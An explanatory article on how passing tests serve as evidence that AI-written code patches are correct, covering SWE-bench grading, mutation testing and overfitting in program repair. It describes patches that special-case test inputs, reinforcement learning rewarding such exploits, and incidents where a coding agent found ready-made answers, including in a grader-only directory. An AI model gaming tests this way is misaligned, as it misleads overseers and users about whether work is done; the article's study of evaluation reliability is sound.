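# Tests as evidence that an AI-written code patch is correct, and how test-based grading is gamed

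## What a test can show about a patch

A software test is a short program that runs another program with a chosen input and checks the result. Developers have long used tests to decide whether a code change works, and they now use them for changes written by AI systems too. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done. It can turn a bug report into a patch, which is a proposed code change, usually meant to fix a fault. Its instructions often include adding or updating tests. If the tests pass, a project may merge the patch, a benchmark may count the task as solved, or a training run may reward the model. All three uses rely on passing tests as evidence that the patch is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on what the tests check, who wrote them and whether the agent could see them.

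### Three patches for one fault

In the Gregorian calendar a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that century years qualify only if 400 divides them. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The following function leaves out the 400-year exception (the sign `%` gives the remainder of a division):

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

It gives the right answer for 1900 and the wrong one for 2000. A user reports the fault, and the developers write two tests:

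```python
def test_2000():
    assert is_leap(2000) == True

def test_1900():
    assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

The `assert` line makes the test fail if the condition after it is false. This line is the test oracle, the general term for whatever determines whether a program's output is right. The first test is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the faulty code and passes once someone fixes the fault. The second is a pass-to-pass test, or regression test, which already passes and must still pass after the patch. It is used to catch repairs that break something else.

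Real fail-to-pass tests can be just as small. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one from the algebra library SymPy, where the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The developers added a single assertion, which checks that `kernS` returns the matching expression for exactly that text.

Now suppose three people send in patches, each replacing the function's one line:

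```python
# Patch A
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
# Patch B
return year == 2000 or (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0)
# Patch C
return year % 4 == 0
```

| Version | Test for 2000 | Test for 1900 | New test for 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty original | fails | passes | fails |
| Patch A (correct rule) | passes | passes | passes |
| Patch B (true for 2000 only, among century years) | passes | passes | fails |
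| Patch C (no century rule) | passes | fails | passes |

Patch C fixes 2000 by dropping the century rule, so it fails the pass-to-pass test. Patch B passes both tests. Only a test on another multiple of 400, such as 2400, would expose it, because B is right about every ordinary year and about century years like 1800 and 2100. A cruder version of the same trick, `return year == 2000`, would also pass both tests. A third test on 2024 would catch that version but not B.

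Researchers in automated program repair call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests. A plausible patch is correct if it behaves like the developers' intended fix, and overfitting otherwise (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, *ComPass*, 2026). A and B are both plausible, but B overfits. Repair tools in this tradition generate candidate patches, run the tests and discard the patches that fail, so the incorrect patches that remain are all overfitting.

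### When a pass is evidence

A passing test is evidence for a patch only so far as a wrong patch would have failed it. The test for 2000 is good evidence that someone changed the function's answer for 2000, and it is no help at all in telling A from B. Bayes' rule puts the same point in numbers:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

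Suppose half of all incoming patches are correct, and correct patches always pass. If one in ten wrong patches also passes, a pass raises the chance that a patch is correct from 50% to about 91%. If half of the wrong patches pass, it raises the chance to only 67%. If all of them pass, the result carries no information, however many tests ran.

The last term in the formula, the chance that a wrong patch passes, depends on how wrong patches come about as well as on the tests. A programmer who misremembers the calendar is very unlikely to write patch B by accident, but an author who has read the test for 2000 and only wants it to pass can write B in seconds. Passing that test is therefore stronger evidence of a correct patch from the first author than from the second. This is why graders use held-out tests, which the agent never sees. Hiding the tests helps less than one might expect when the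 bug report already names the failing input, as it does here and did for `kernS`.

### Measuring the tests themselves

If the worth of a pass depends on the tests, it would be useful to grade the tests. The cheapest measure is code coverage, which Ivankovic, Just and Fraser (2019), in *Code coverage at Google*, describe as the degree to which a test suite exercises a system. In its usual form it is the share of executable lines that at least one test runs. For judging a patch, a narrower figure says more. Diff coverage counts only the lines the patch adds or changes:

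$$\text{diff coverage}=\frac{\text{covered changed lines}}{\text{covered changed lines}+\text{missed changed lines}}$$

Diff coverage is the percentage of a patch's executable lines that the tests run. If a patch adds ten executable lines and the tests run seven of them, its diff coverage is 70%, even if the file's overall coverage is 95%. Reviewers of the Chromium browser's code see both percentages, as Chromium's *Code Coverage in Gerrit* explains. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) uses diff coverage on agents' pull requests, which are patches submitted to a project for its maintainers to review and merge. Existing tests often don't run the new lines in these patches.

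A missed line is informative, since no test can fail because of a line it never runs. A covered line is much less so. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, advise reviewers to look at the particular lines left uncovered and not to fix on a target percentage. The leap-year function shows why a high figure can be empty. It has one line, and this test runs it:

```python
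def test_runs():
    is_leap(2000)
```

Coverage and diff coverage are both 100%, but the test passes on the faulty original and on all three patches, because without an assertion it checks only that the program doesn't crash. A bare call to `kernS` would have failed before the fix, since the fault there was a crash, but a bare call cannot detect a wrong return value.

Mutation testing closes part of this gap. A tool makes copies of the code, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on each copy, or mutant. A failing test shows that the suite can detect that fault. If every test passes, the mutant survives, which means the code could be wrong in that place without the tests catching it. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that copies text into a new buffer and returns the buffer. Its test covers every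 line but checks only that the result exists, so it still passes after the tool deletes the line that does the copying.

One of the alterations in that paper replaces "a and b" with either half alone. In patch A, keeping the left half gives `year % 4 == 0`, which is patch C, and the test for 1900 fails as it should. Keeping the right half gives `year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0`. This mutant makes 2023 a leap year, but both tests still pass because the suite contains no ordinary year. Full coverage did not reveal this gap.

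Mutation testing would still not expose patch B, because it alters existing code and B's fault is that the 400-year rule is missing. Changing B's `year == 2000` to `year >= 2000` does produce a mutant that passes the existing tests, and a careful reader might then notice the odd comparison. But a new test on 2100 would catch that mutant, and B would still pass. To expose B, someone who knows the calendar has to think of testing 2400.

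Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing and developer attention. Google's system mutates only changed lines that some test already covers, and it shows selected surviving mutants to the author and reviewers. Google's developers at first judged 85% of reported mutants unproductive, meaning that the mutant behaved like the original code or that a test against it would not improve the suite. Filters based on their feedback reduced that share to 11%.

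### Three uses of the result

The oldest use of test results is deciding whether to accept a patch into a project. Petrović and colleagues report that Google does more than 150 million test runs a day to check 40,000 submitted changes. A reviewer usually reads the change too, with coverage and surviving mutants shown on the same screen. The author of the patch often writes the new tests. A wrong verdict puts a fault into a working product or delays a good repair.

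When a model is scored on a benchmark, by contrast, the tests come from elsewhere, a program called the grader turns the test results into a verdict, and usually nobody reads the patch. A single wrong verdict harms no user, but it makes the score misleading. If errors affect all models equally, the ranking may still be correct even though every score is wrong.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. When test results determine the reward and patch B earns as much as patch A, the model learns to write patches like B. Special-casing an input is only one of several ways to pass the tests without doing the work. A weakness in the tests that would make a benchmark score wrong by only a point or two can, in training, teach the model to exploit it regularly.

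The same tools are often used for both scoring and training. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that builds repair tasks for either purpose. The pipeline keeps a task only if the tests fail before the reference patch (the fix made by the project's own developers) and pass after it. Whether they failed or passed was judged by the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Manual inspection showed that this method let in some false cases. In one, a structural error had kept the tests from running properly before the patch, so their failure didn't show that they had detected the fault.

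### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The SWE-bench benchmark made this kind of grading standard for coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying its reference patch, and dropped every task without at least one fail-to-pass test (one that failed before the patch and passed after it), which left 2,294 tasks.

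The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The tests stay hidden. Once the model has produced a patch, the original procedure runs as follows:

1. The grader restores the project to its state before the fix and installs it.
2. It adds the developers' tests, then applies the model's patch. If the patch does not apply, the grader tries to repair its formatting, and a second failure scores zero.
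3. It runs the test files that the developers' pull request had edited.
4. It reads the log and looks up each test on the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists.

The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the log counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that half a fix, a fix that breaks something else and no valid patch at all receive the same score. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the current version runs the evaluation inside a container, a sealed copy of the software environment, so that results do not vary from machine to machine. Its grading code, published in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, does not count a skipped fail-to-pass test as a pass.

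The median task in the original set has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so the direct evidence that the fault is gone is often a single test. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the developers' pull request touched. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a patch can therefore break code that other test files check and still count as resolved. Researchers who ran the full suites found such patches. Tests that the agent writes do not count toward the verdict. In the prompt for its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation, Epoch AI tells the model to leave tests alone because the project's own tests will be used to grade it.

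SWE-bench Verified is a screened subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task. They rated whether the issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They did not separately rate whether the tests would *accept* wrong solutions, but they could mention this in a free comment. The `kernS` test deserved the best possible mark it received for not rejecting valid solutions, but a patch that special-cased the one piece of text in the test would also pass.

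Even the fail-to-pass label needs checking. *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) reran the developers' tests and dropped 44 of the 500 tasks because the tests did not go from failing to passing or ran no line of the reference patch. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports that some tests in two Java benchmarks passed on both the faulty and the fixed code.

OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some tests reject correct patches, and some models had been trained on the solutions. It recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead, but OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because the tests check so little of the requested feature that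 an incomplete fix passes.

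## The case for requiring tests with every patch

Many maintainers, benchmark builders and trainers of coding models consider a patch unfinished without a test. They accept that a pass can mislead, as it does for patch B in the leap-year example. But they argue that a test that fails before the patch and passes after it provides evidence that would take more effort to get any other way.

A bug report is a claim that a program misbehaves. When `test_2000` fails on the old code, anyone can see the fault, and a developer who can't get the test to fail has probably misread the report or is working on a version without the fault. The assertion also specifies what the program should have done, so a maintainer who thinks `True` is the wrong answer for 2000 can object to that one line before reading the repair. After the merge, the test stays in the suite, so if someone later cleans up the date code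 and drops the 400-year exception, the next test run will fail.

Running the test takes seconds, and nobody has to judge the output. That helps a maintainer reviewing the fifth revision of a patch, and it is much more helpful to a benchmark builder with thousands of patches to score. Reinforcement learning almost requires it, because a training run has to grade far more patches than people could read.

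People usually objected to requiring tests because tests took work to write and keep up to date. The software developer Simon Willison, in *First run the tests*, thinks this objection no longer holds because a coding agent can write the tests in minutes. He says that code nobody has run works only by luck, and he calls automated tests "no longer optional" for anyone working with agents.

### What projects ask of contributors

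The web framework Django, whose past faults supply many SWE-bench tasks, tells contributors that a good fix should include a regression test to check the corrected behaviour and stop the fault from coming back. The reviewers' checklist in Django's *Submitting contributions* adds that "the test should fail before the fix is applied". This condition would exclude the assertion-free `test_runs`, which had full coverage but passed on the faulty function. Once the patch is merged, its fail-to-pass test becomes a pass-to-pass test for the next patch, which is why Django calls it a regression test.

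LLVM, a large collection of compiler tools, words its rule more strictly. Developers "are required to create test cases for any bugs fixed" and for new features (quoted in Ballman, 2025, *Refresh Developer Policy text*). The merge checklist for CPython, the standard implementation of Python, includes the question of whether the test suite passes (*Accepting pull requests*, Python Developer's Guide).

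*Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython* also asks contributors who use AI to "write tests that actually exercise the change". It forbids altering or bypassing existing tests, or removing wanted functionality, to make a failing patch pass. The two rules belong together because a contributor who must add and update tests has a legitimate reason to edit the files used to check the patch.

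Some projects give coding agents instructions in an AGENTS.md file, which covers build commands, conventions and testing. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, and its published sample includes the line "Add or update tests for the code you change, even if nobody asked." The sample shows what the format's designers recommend, but projects may write something different in their own files. It also does not show how often agents follow such an instruction.

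### Tests as an entry condition

SWE-bench turned the maintainers' habit of requiring tests with patches into a selection rule by admitting only pull requests that changed test files. Jimenez and colleagues took such a change to mean that the contributor had probably written a test for the issue. They wanted tasks that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check, and repair tasks with tests fit that description.

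Requiring tests makes the dataset smaller. When the same team collected training data, they dropped the requirement and gathered 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other Python projects, a much larger set than they would have had with it. They could do without tests because their model learned by imitating the developers' patches, which didn't require running any code. A benchmark that keeps the requirement leaves out every fix that developers merged without a test, and those fixes may well differ in kind from the rest.

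Reinforcement learning brought back the requirement for tests, because the model writes its own patches during training and each one must be graded. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey since extended to May 2026, reports that 24 of the 39 representative models released from February 2025 onwards were trained with reinforcement learning.

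Other benchmarks grade test writing as a separate skill. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 310 tasks in which agents resolve issues in Java and Go projects and another 310 in which they write regression tests that verify a fix. The best success rate was 23.87% for resolving issues and 13.87% for writing tests. If agents are better at writing fixes than tests, requiring a test with every patch relies on their weaker skill, which counts against the requirement.

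### Writing the missing test from the report

On the day a bug report arrives, the project usually has no test that shows the fault. A repair system that wants one has to write it. *Agentless* (2024) describes a system that takes a language model through fixed stages instead of letting it choose its own actions, and its way of checking patches is a good model of the general workflow:

1. The model reads the issue and writes a complete test script, 40 times over. Each script should print "Issue reproduced" if the fault appears, "Issue resolved" if it doesn't, and "Other issues" if something unexpected happens.
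2. The system runs every script on the old code and throws away those that don't print "Issue reproduced".
3. It strips comments, spacing and naming differences from the remaining scripts and keeps the one that occurs most often.
4. It runs the project's existing tests on the old code and notes which pass. The model then picks out any that a correct fix might have to change, and the rest serve as regression tests.
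5. The system runs these regression tests on 40 candidate patches and keeps the patches with the fewest failures.
6. Among those, it keeps the patches that make the script print "Issue resolved". If there are none, it ignores the script.
7. It picks the patch that occurs most often, again after removing superficial differences.

The paper's example comes from SQLFluff, a style checker for database queries. One of its rules recommends the function `COALESCE` over `IFNULL` and `NVL`. The script runs the checker on a query that contains both `IFNULL` and `NVL`. The checker should return two warnings, each naming the function it is about. If it returns any other number, the script prints "Other issues", because something other than the reported fault has happened.

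Using GPT-4o, the system resolved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the benchmark, at an average cost of $0.70. Using the benchmark's own list of pass-to-pass tests in place of step 4 would have given 98, so relying on the model's guess about which old tests to trust lowered the total by only two. *PatchPilot* (2025) describes a variant in which a language model judges the output of the reproduction script. This variant also runs three existing test files that the model selects as relevant, and ranks the patches by the tests they pass.

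Step 2 is the weak point because it shows only that the script fails on the old code, not that it fails for the reported reason. The "Other issues" message catches some problems, such as a crash during setup, but it can't catch a wrong expectation. Suppose the model misreads the leap-year report and writes a script that expects `True` for 2100. The old function returns `False`, so the script prints "Issue reproduced" and is kept. Patch A, which is correct, also returns `False` for 2100 and fails the script, while Patch C, which drops the century rule altogether, passes it.

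Here the rest of the procedure keeps the faulty script from affecting the result, provided the test for 1900 is still among the regression tests. That test eliminates C at step 5. Without it, the script would have selected the wrong patch. A and B both fail the script, so the system ignores it and falls back on the old tests, which both patches pass. The vote in step 7 then goes to whichever of the two the model wrote more often.

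Good reproduction tests were hard to get from the models of early 2025. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Otter, a system that writes such tests. Otter produced a test that failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch for 31.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With six attempts per task, each prompted differently, at least one test met this criterion for 49.8% of tasks. They point out that generated tests may fail because of errors such as a missing module or a wrong argument type, which often have nothing to do with the reported issue.

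### Running old tests during the repair

A project's existing tests passed while the fault was there, so they can't detect it. They can still detect what a patch breaks, and their code shows how the project's functions are meant to work. But they are difficult to use because there are so many. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 11,769 tests per task in SWE-bench Verified, and a full run took nearly 24 minutes on average across the Verified and Lite tasks.

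TestPrune reduces the number of tests in the suite. A language model reads the issue and lists suspicious functions, then lists ten test files that seem relevant to them. The tool measures which lines of those functions each test runs. It selects the tests that run the most lines, stops counting those lines, and repeats until no other test would add a new line. When many tests tie, the model chooses among them. On average, the tool selects nine tests, which run in 52 seconds.

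Chen and colleagues gave two open-source coding agents a command that runs the selected tests, and told them to use it at the start of the work and again after writing a patch.

| Agent and benchmark | Resolved before | Resolved with TestPrune | Newly resolved | Lost | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | 170 | 186 | 24 | 8 | $1.18 to $0.91 |
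| Trae Agent, SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 325 | 351 | 43 | 17 | $0.62 to $0.57 |

One Django task shows where the gain comes from. The obvious fix repaired queries that followed several links between database tables but broke queries that followed only one. With the selected tests, the agent saw the breakage right after its first patch and had a correct fix six steps later. Without them, it noticed the breakage at step 64, spent more than 50 further steps without making progress, and submitted a wrong patch.

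In most of the lost tasks, the selected tests exercised the general area but missed the reported fault. They all passed, and the agent took that as confirmation and stopped looking. Although a failing old test gives the agent definite information about its patch, a set of passing old tests may give it very little information about the fault.

Chen and colleagues also tried the selected tests in Agentless, which has no agent that could stop early. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, swapping in TestPrune's regression tests raised the number of resolved tasks from 254 to 260. Adding Otter's reproduction tests to Agentless's own raised it to 278. Most of the improvement came from the reproduction tests, which target the reported fault, as advocates of requiring tests would expect.

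### Four checks on a security patch

The most direct evidence for this view comes from security repairs. A vulnerability report usually includes an input that crashes the program, and many benchmarks check only that the patch stops the crash. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 historical faults from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, and ran four checks on each patch.

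| Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Build | Does the patched program still compile and link? |
| Known crashing input | Does the input from the report still cause the crash? |
| Regression suite | Do the tests that existed before the fix still pass? |
| Developer's test | Does the patch behave as the developers intended on inputs close to the fault? |

They ran the crashing input ten times per patch because some crashes are intermittent. They took the developer's test from the commit that fixed the fault, and left out faults whose fix came with no meaningful test. They also kept only cases where the developers' own patch passed all four checks.

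A fault in PHP's `range` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints, shows what the fourth check adds. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the code treated a mixture of types as text. The developers replaced the faulty type check. A more defensive patch keeps that check and raises an error whenever either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old test suite. But the defensive patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' new test checks the exact output of that call, so only their patch passes.

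Le and colleagues then ran three Claude models on all 112 faults, without showing them the crashing inputs.

| Model | Crash gone | Old suite passes | Developer's test passes | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

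Opus 4.7 solves nearly all of the benchmark when patches are judged only by whether they stop the crash. Adding the developers' tests lowers its score by about 30 points. It failed the developer's test on 44 faults but the old suite on only six, so at least 38 of those 44 patches passed every test the project had before the fix. This is a strong argument for asking for a new test with each fix, at least for faults of this kind.

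A developer's test can be too narrow and reject a sound alternative, so fewer than a third of the crash-stopping patches may have been wrong. Le and colleagues treat the pass rate as a lower bound on real quality. They also warn that their selection probably favours well-maintained projects.

Two further experiments with Sonnet 4.0 varied what the agent knew. Including the build and test scripts in the prompt raised the share of C and C++ patches that stopped the crash from 72% to 92%. The share that passed the developer's test rose from 28% to 36%, an increase of two patches out of 25. In Go, where the crashing input is a short readable program, showing it to the agent raised the share that stopped the crash from 69.4% to 95.2% and the share that passed the developer's test from 41.9% to 48.4%. In C and C++, the input was mostly an opaque binary file, and showing it changed neither rate.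 These are single runs, but the Go result is large enough to take seriously. Seeing the crashing input improved the agent's results on that input far more than on the developer's test, which it could not read.

Le and colleagues also describe five incidents from runs of the coding agent Claude Code. In three, the agent found a ready-made answer, one on the web, one in the project's version history and one in a directory meant only for the grader. In another, a hidden safety check before each command waited two minutes for a model that the setup couldn't reach, and the delay could be mistaken for a lack of ability.

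In the fifth incident, the agent repaired a fault in Fiber, a web framework for Go, and extended an existing test to cover the repair, as instructed. The developers had changed the same lines of that test file. Their version conflicted with the agent's when the grader tried to add it, and the grader recorded a correct patch as a failure. Such conflicts affected about 32% of cases in one full run. A grader can avoid penalising agents for writing the tests maintainers ask for by restoring the affected test files before it adds the developers' tests. It should also report a test it could not install separately from a test that failed.

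Le and colleagues also reviewed 13 existing benchmarks and datasets. Three of them, SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix, test a patch only on the crashing input, and by that standard the defensive PHP patch is a success.

### Incomplete checks can grow

Advocates of the requirement concede that tests are incomplete. PHP's suite had no test for `range(9.9, '0')` until somebody fixed the function, and the leap-year suite still has none for 2400. They reply that people can add to an incomplete suite, but not to a judgement that nobody wrote down. Once a developer adds the test for 2400, every later patch has to pass it, and a grader can rerun it on patches it accepted last year and catch B. A reviewer who knows the leap-year rules might also catch B by reading it, but the next reviewer would need to know them too.

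The comparison is a little unfair to reviewers, who can leave comments, though nobody can run a comment against the next patch. A more serious problem is that a suite grows only where someone has already seen a gap, often because a user ran into it, so new tests improve later verdicts but do little for the patch under review today. Assertions also can't express everything a maintainer cares about, such as whether the fix is in the right place or whether anyone will understand it in a year. Django's procedure allows for this by listing documentation and backwards compatibility alongside the regression test, and by having a person with merge rights review the patch before committing it.

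## The case that passing tests shows too little

Years before language models could write code, researchers in automated program repair built tools that generated patches and accepted any that passed the tests. Many of these researchers came to distrust that method, holding that a patch that passes the tests is only plausible and that someone has to establish its correctness by other means.

### Searching for any edit that passes

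GenProg, the best-known early tool, started from a faulty C program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It looked for any edit that made the whole suite pass. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe the search:

1. GenProg runs the tests and picks out the code that the failing tests execute.
2. It makes a set of random patches to that code. Each patch deletes something or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program.
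3. It runs the tests on every patched version and scores each patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes.
4. It selects some patches, using the scores, then combines and alters them to make the next set.
5. It stops when a patch passes every test or the time runs out.

The tests were GenProg's only information about what the program should do. For most faults in its main benchmark, only one test failed. The unpatched program therefore scored nearly as well as a finished repair, and the scores gave the search little guidance. Two later tools changed the search but kept the same standard of success. RSRepair tried random edits, and AE searched deterministically.

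GenProg was reported to fix 55 of 105 faults. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked its 414 patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found that 304 gave a wrong result on at least one test they had supposedly passed.

The grading code caused the problem. To test patches for PHP bugs, it ran the test script using the patched copy of PHP and checked only part of the exit code. If the patch made PHP crash, that part was zero, so the grader recorded a pass. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked the exit code but not the output.

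After the grading was repaired, Qi and colleagues read each patch that actually passed. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality.

| Tool | Faults attempted | Reported fixed | Faults with a plausible patch | Faults with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

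Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. It did at least as well as the other three tools because they had mostly been deleting code too. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or an early exit. Typically, only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature made all the tests pass. One libtiff patch deleted a badly written overflow check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Another patch left the compression tool gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

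Deleting code is sometimes the right repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) shows a Kali patch for PHP's `substr_compare` function that has the same effect as the developers' fix, which removed an `if` statement. A reviewer could not tell that patch from the gzip one by the test results alone.

Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran it again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the faults, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The better tests eliminated the wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones, probably because it could not construct them. According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), the correct patches that later tools found for these faults required edits that GenProg, RSRepair and AE could not make.

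### How often the early tools were wrong

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) gives overfitting rates of 92% to 98% for GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Those figures match the share of attempted faults for which a tool had no correct patch (22 of 24 for RSRepair, 103 of 105 for GenProg), so they include faults for which the tool had no plausible patch either. Among faults with a plausible patch, the share without a correct one was 80% for RSRepair and 89% for GenProg and AE. The paper also quotes a later range of 73% to 81%, measured on two collections of C programs.

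Smith and colleagues measured overfitting differently, using 998 faulty programs from a beginners' course in C. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated automatically from a model solution. They gave the repair tools the instructor's suite and kept the generated one for grading. The median GenProg patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the generated ones. The 75% is the share of tests a typical patch passed, so it does not mean that a quarter of the patches were wrong.

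Using more of the instructor's tests led to better patches. But when a program already passed most of its tests, both main tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. The students' own repairs also overfitted, with no statistically significant difference between students and tools.

All these rates describe tools from before language models and should not be applied to current coding agents. An agent reads the bug report, knows a great deal about how programs normally work, and can write code that appears nowhere in the project. It can often write the developers' exact fix. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) examines 55,466 patches from 14 language-model set-ups, including GPT-4 and several much smaller models. Of these, 1,305 matched the developers' fix. People reviewed another 1,541 and accepted 239, which gives 1,544 correct patches and 1,302 that only a reviewer rejected.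 A little under half of this group was therefore wrong.

GPT-4 is now old, so newer studies give a better idea of current error rates. They include the vulnerability study by Le and colleagues and one in which the evaluation organisation METR had maintainers review agents' patches.

### Why passing leaves so much open

For the thousand years from 1601 to 2600, the leap-year function answers true or false for each year, so there are $2^{1000}$ ways it could behave. The tests for 2000 and 1900 fix two answers, which leaves $2^{998}$ behaviours that pass. Each test on a new year halves that number, so a hundred more tests would leave $2^{898}$, only one of which matches the Gregorian calendar in every year.

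Most of those behaviours are so absurd that no programmer would write them. Programmers choose among them mainly by knowing how the calendar works, and use the tests to catch slips. GenProg had no such knowledge. Qi and colleagues conclude that a test suite can be good enough for human developers but too weak for a tool that searches for any edit that passes.

In an example from Smith and colleagues, a student's function for finding the median of three numbers returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg patched it twice using the same six generated tests, starting from different random numbers. One patch wrongly returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. The other returned the third number whenever no earlier rule applied.

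| Input | Correct median | Student's version | Shortcut patch | Fallback patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (in the suite) | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 2, 8 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 8, 2, 6 (held out) | 6 | none | 6 | 6 |

The suite had only one input whose second number was smaller than its first, and in that input the third number happened to be the median. Both patches passed all six tests. The fallback patch is correct for any three numbers, but the shortcut patch fails two of the instructor's seven tests, one more than the unrepaired program did.

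### Why generated tests did not help much

If the suite is too small, a computer can write more tests. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, tried this on 224 faults from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects. They describe a repair by the inputs whose results it changes. With $I_{\text{bug}}$ for the inputs that the program handles wrongly and $I_{\text{patch}}$ for those whose results the patch changes, a perfect patch satisfies

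$$I_{\text{patch}}=I_{\text{bug}}$$

and corrects every one of those results. An overfitting patch may correct only part of $I_{\text{bug}}$, as Patch B does when it corrects 2000 and leaves 2400 wrong. It may also damage results that were right. Patch C does this to 1900, and it would count as plausible if the suite had no test for that year.

A test generator can choose inputs, but it also needs the correct outputs, and Yu and colleagues had only the faulty program to supply them. They give the example of an addition function that subtracts whenever its first argument is 10. A generator that tries 10 and 8 gets 2 and writes a test that requires 2, so a correct repair will fail it. The leap-year function has the same problem. The year 2400 would expose Patch B, but the faulty function returns false for that year. Patch B would pass a test generated from that function, and Patch A, the correct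 one, would fail it.

Yu and colleagues knew of this danger and designed two methods to avoid it. For jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, they collected every plausible patch it found in two hours and kept the one that failed the fewest generated tests. For Nopol, which uses a logic solver to build conditions, they added the generated tests one at a time and dropped any that left Nopol unable to find a patch within the time limit.

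The extra tests changed the patch in at least some runs for 26 of the 27 faults that jGenProg could patch, but no wrong patch became correct. For one fault, 13 of 30 runs replaced a correct patch with a wrong one. Nopol's patch changed for 34 of 42 faults, and one wrong patch became correct. The developers had fixed that fault by changing the condition `fa * fb >= 0.0` to `fa * fb > 0.0`. Nopol first added a second condition that contradicted the original, so the code inside could never run. With the extra tests, it instead added `fa * fb != 0.0`, which has the same effect as the developers' change.

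### Other ways to check a patch

The simplest check is to compare the AI-written patch with the developers' fix. A program removes comments and spacing from both and compares their structure. If they match, the AI-written patch is as good as the developers' fix. A mismatch is very weak evidence that the patch is wrong, since most bugs can be fixed in more than one way.

If the developers' fix is available, it can also supply the expected outputs that Yu and colleagues lacked. Ye and colleagues ran two test generators on the developers' fixed version and recorded its behavior on each input. They ran the resulting tests on the candidate patch and classed it as overfitting if any test failed. For the leap-year function, a test on 2400 would now require the result to be true, and Patch B would fail it.

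They applied this method to 638 patches from 14 repair tools, using almost 4.5 million generated tests. It caught 274 of the 381 patches that reviewers had called overfitting, or 72%, and wrongly rejected 6 of the 257 correct ones. It also found ten overfitting patches that their own authors had classed as correct. A patch that passes may still be wrong on an input that the generated tests don't cover.

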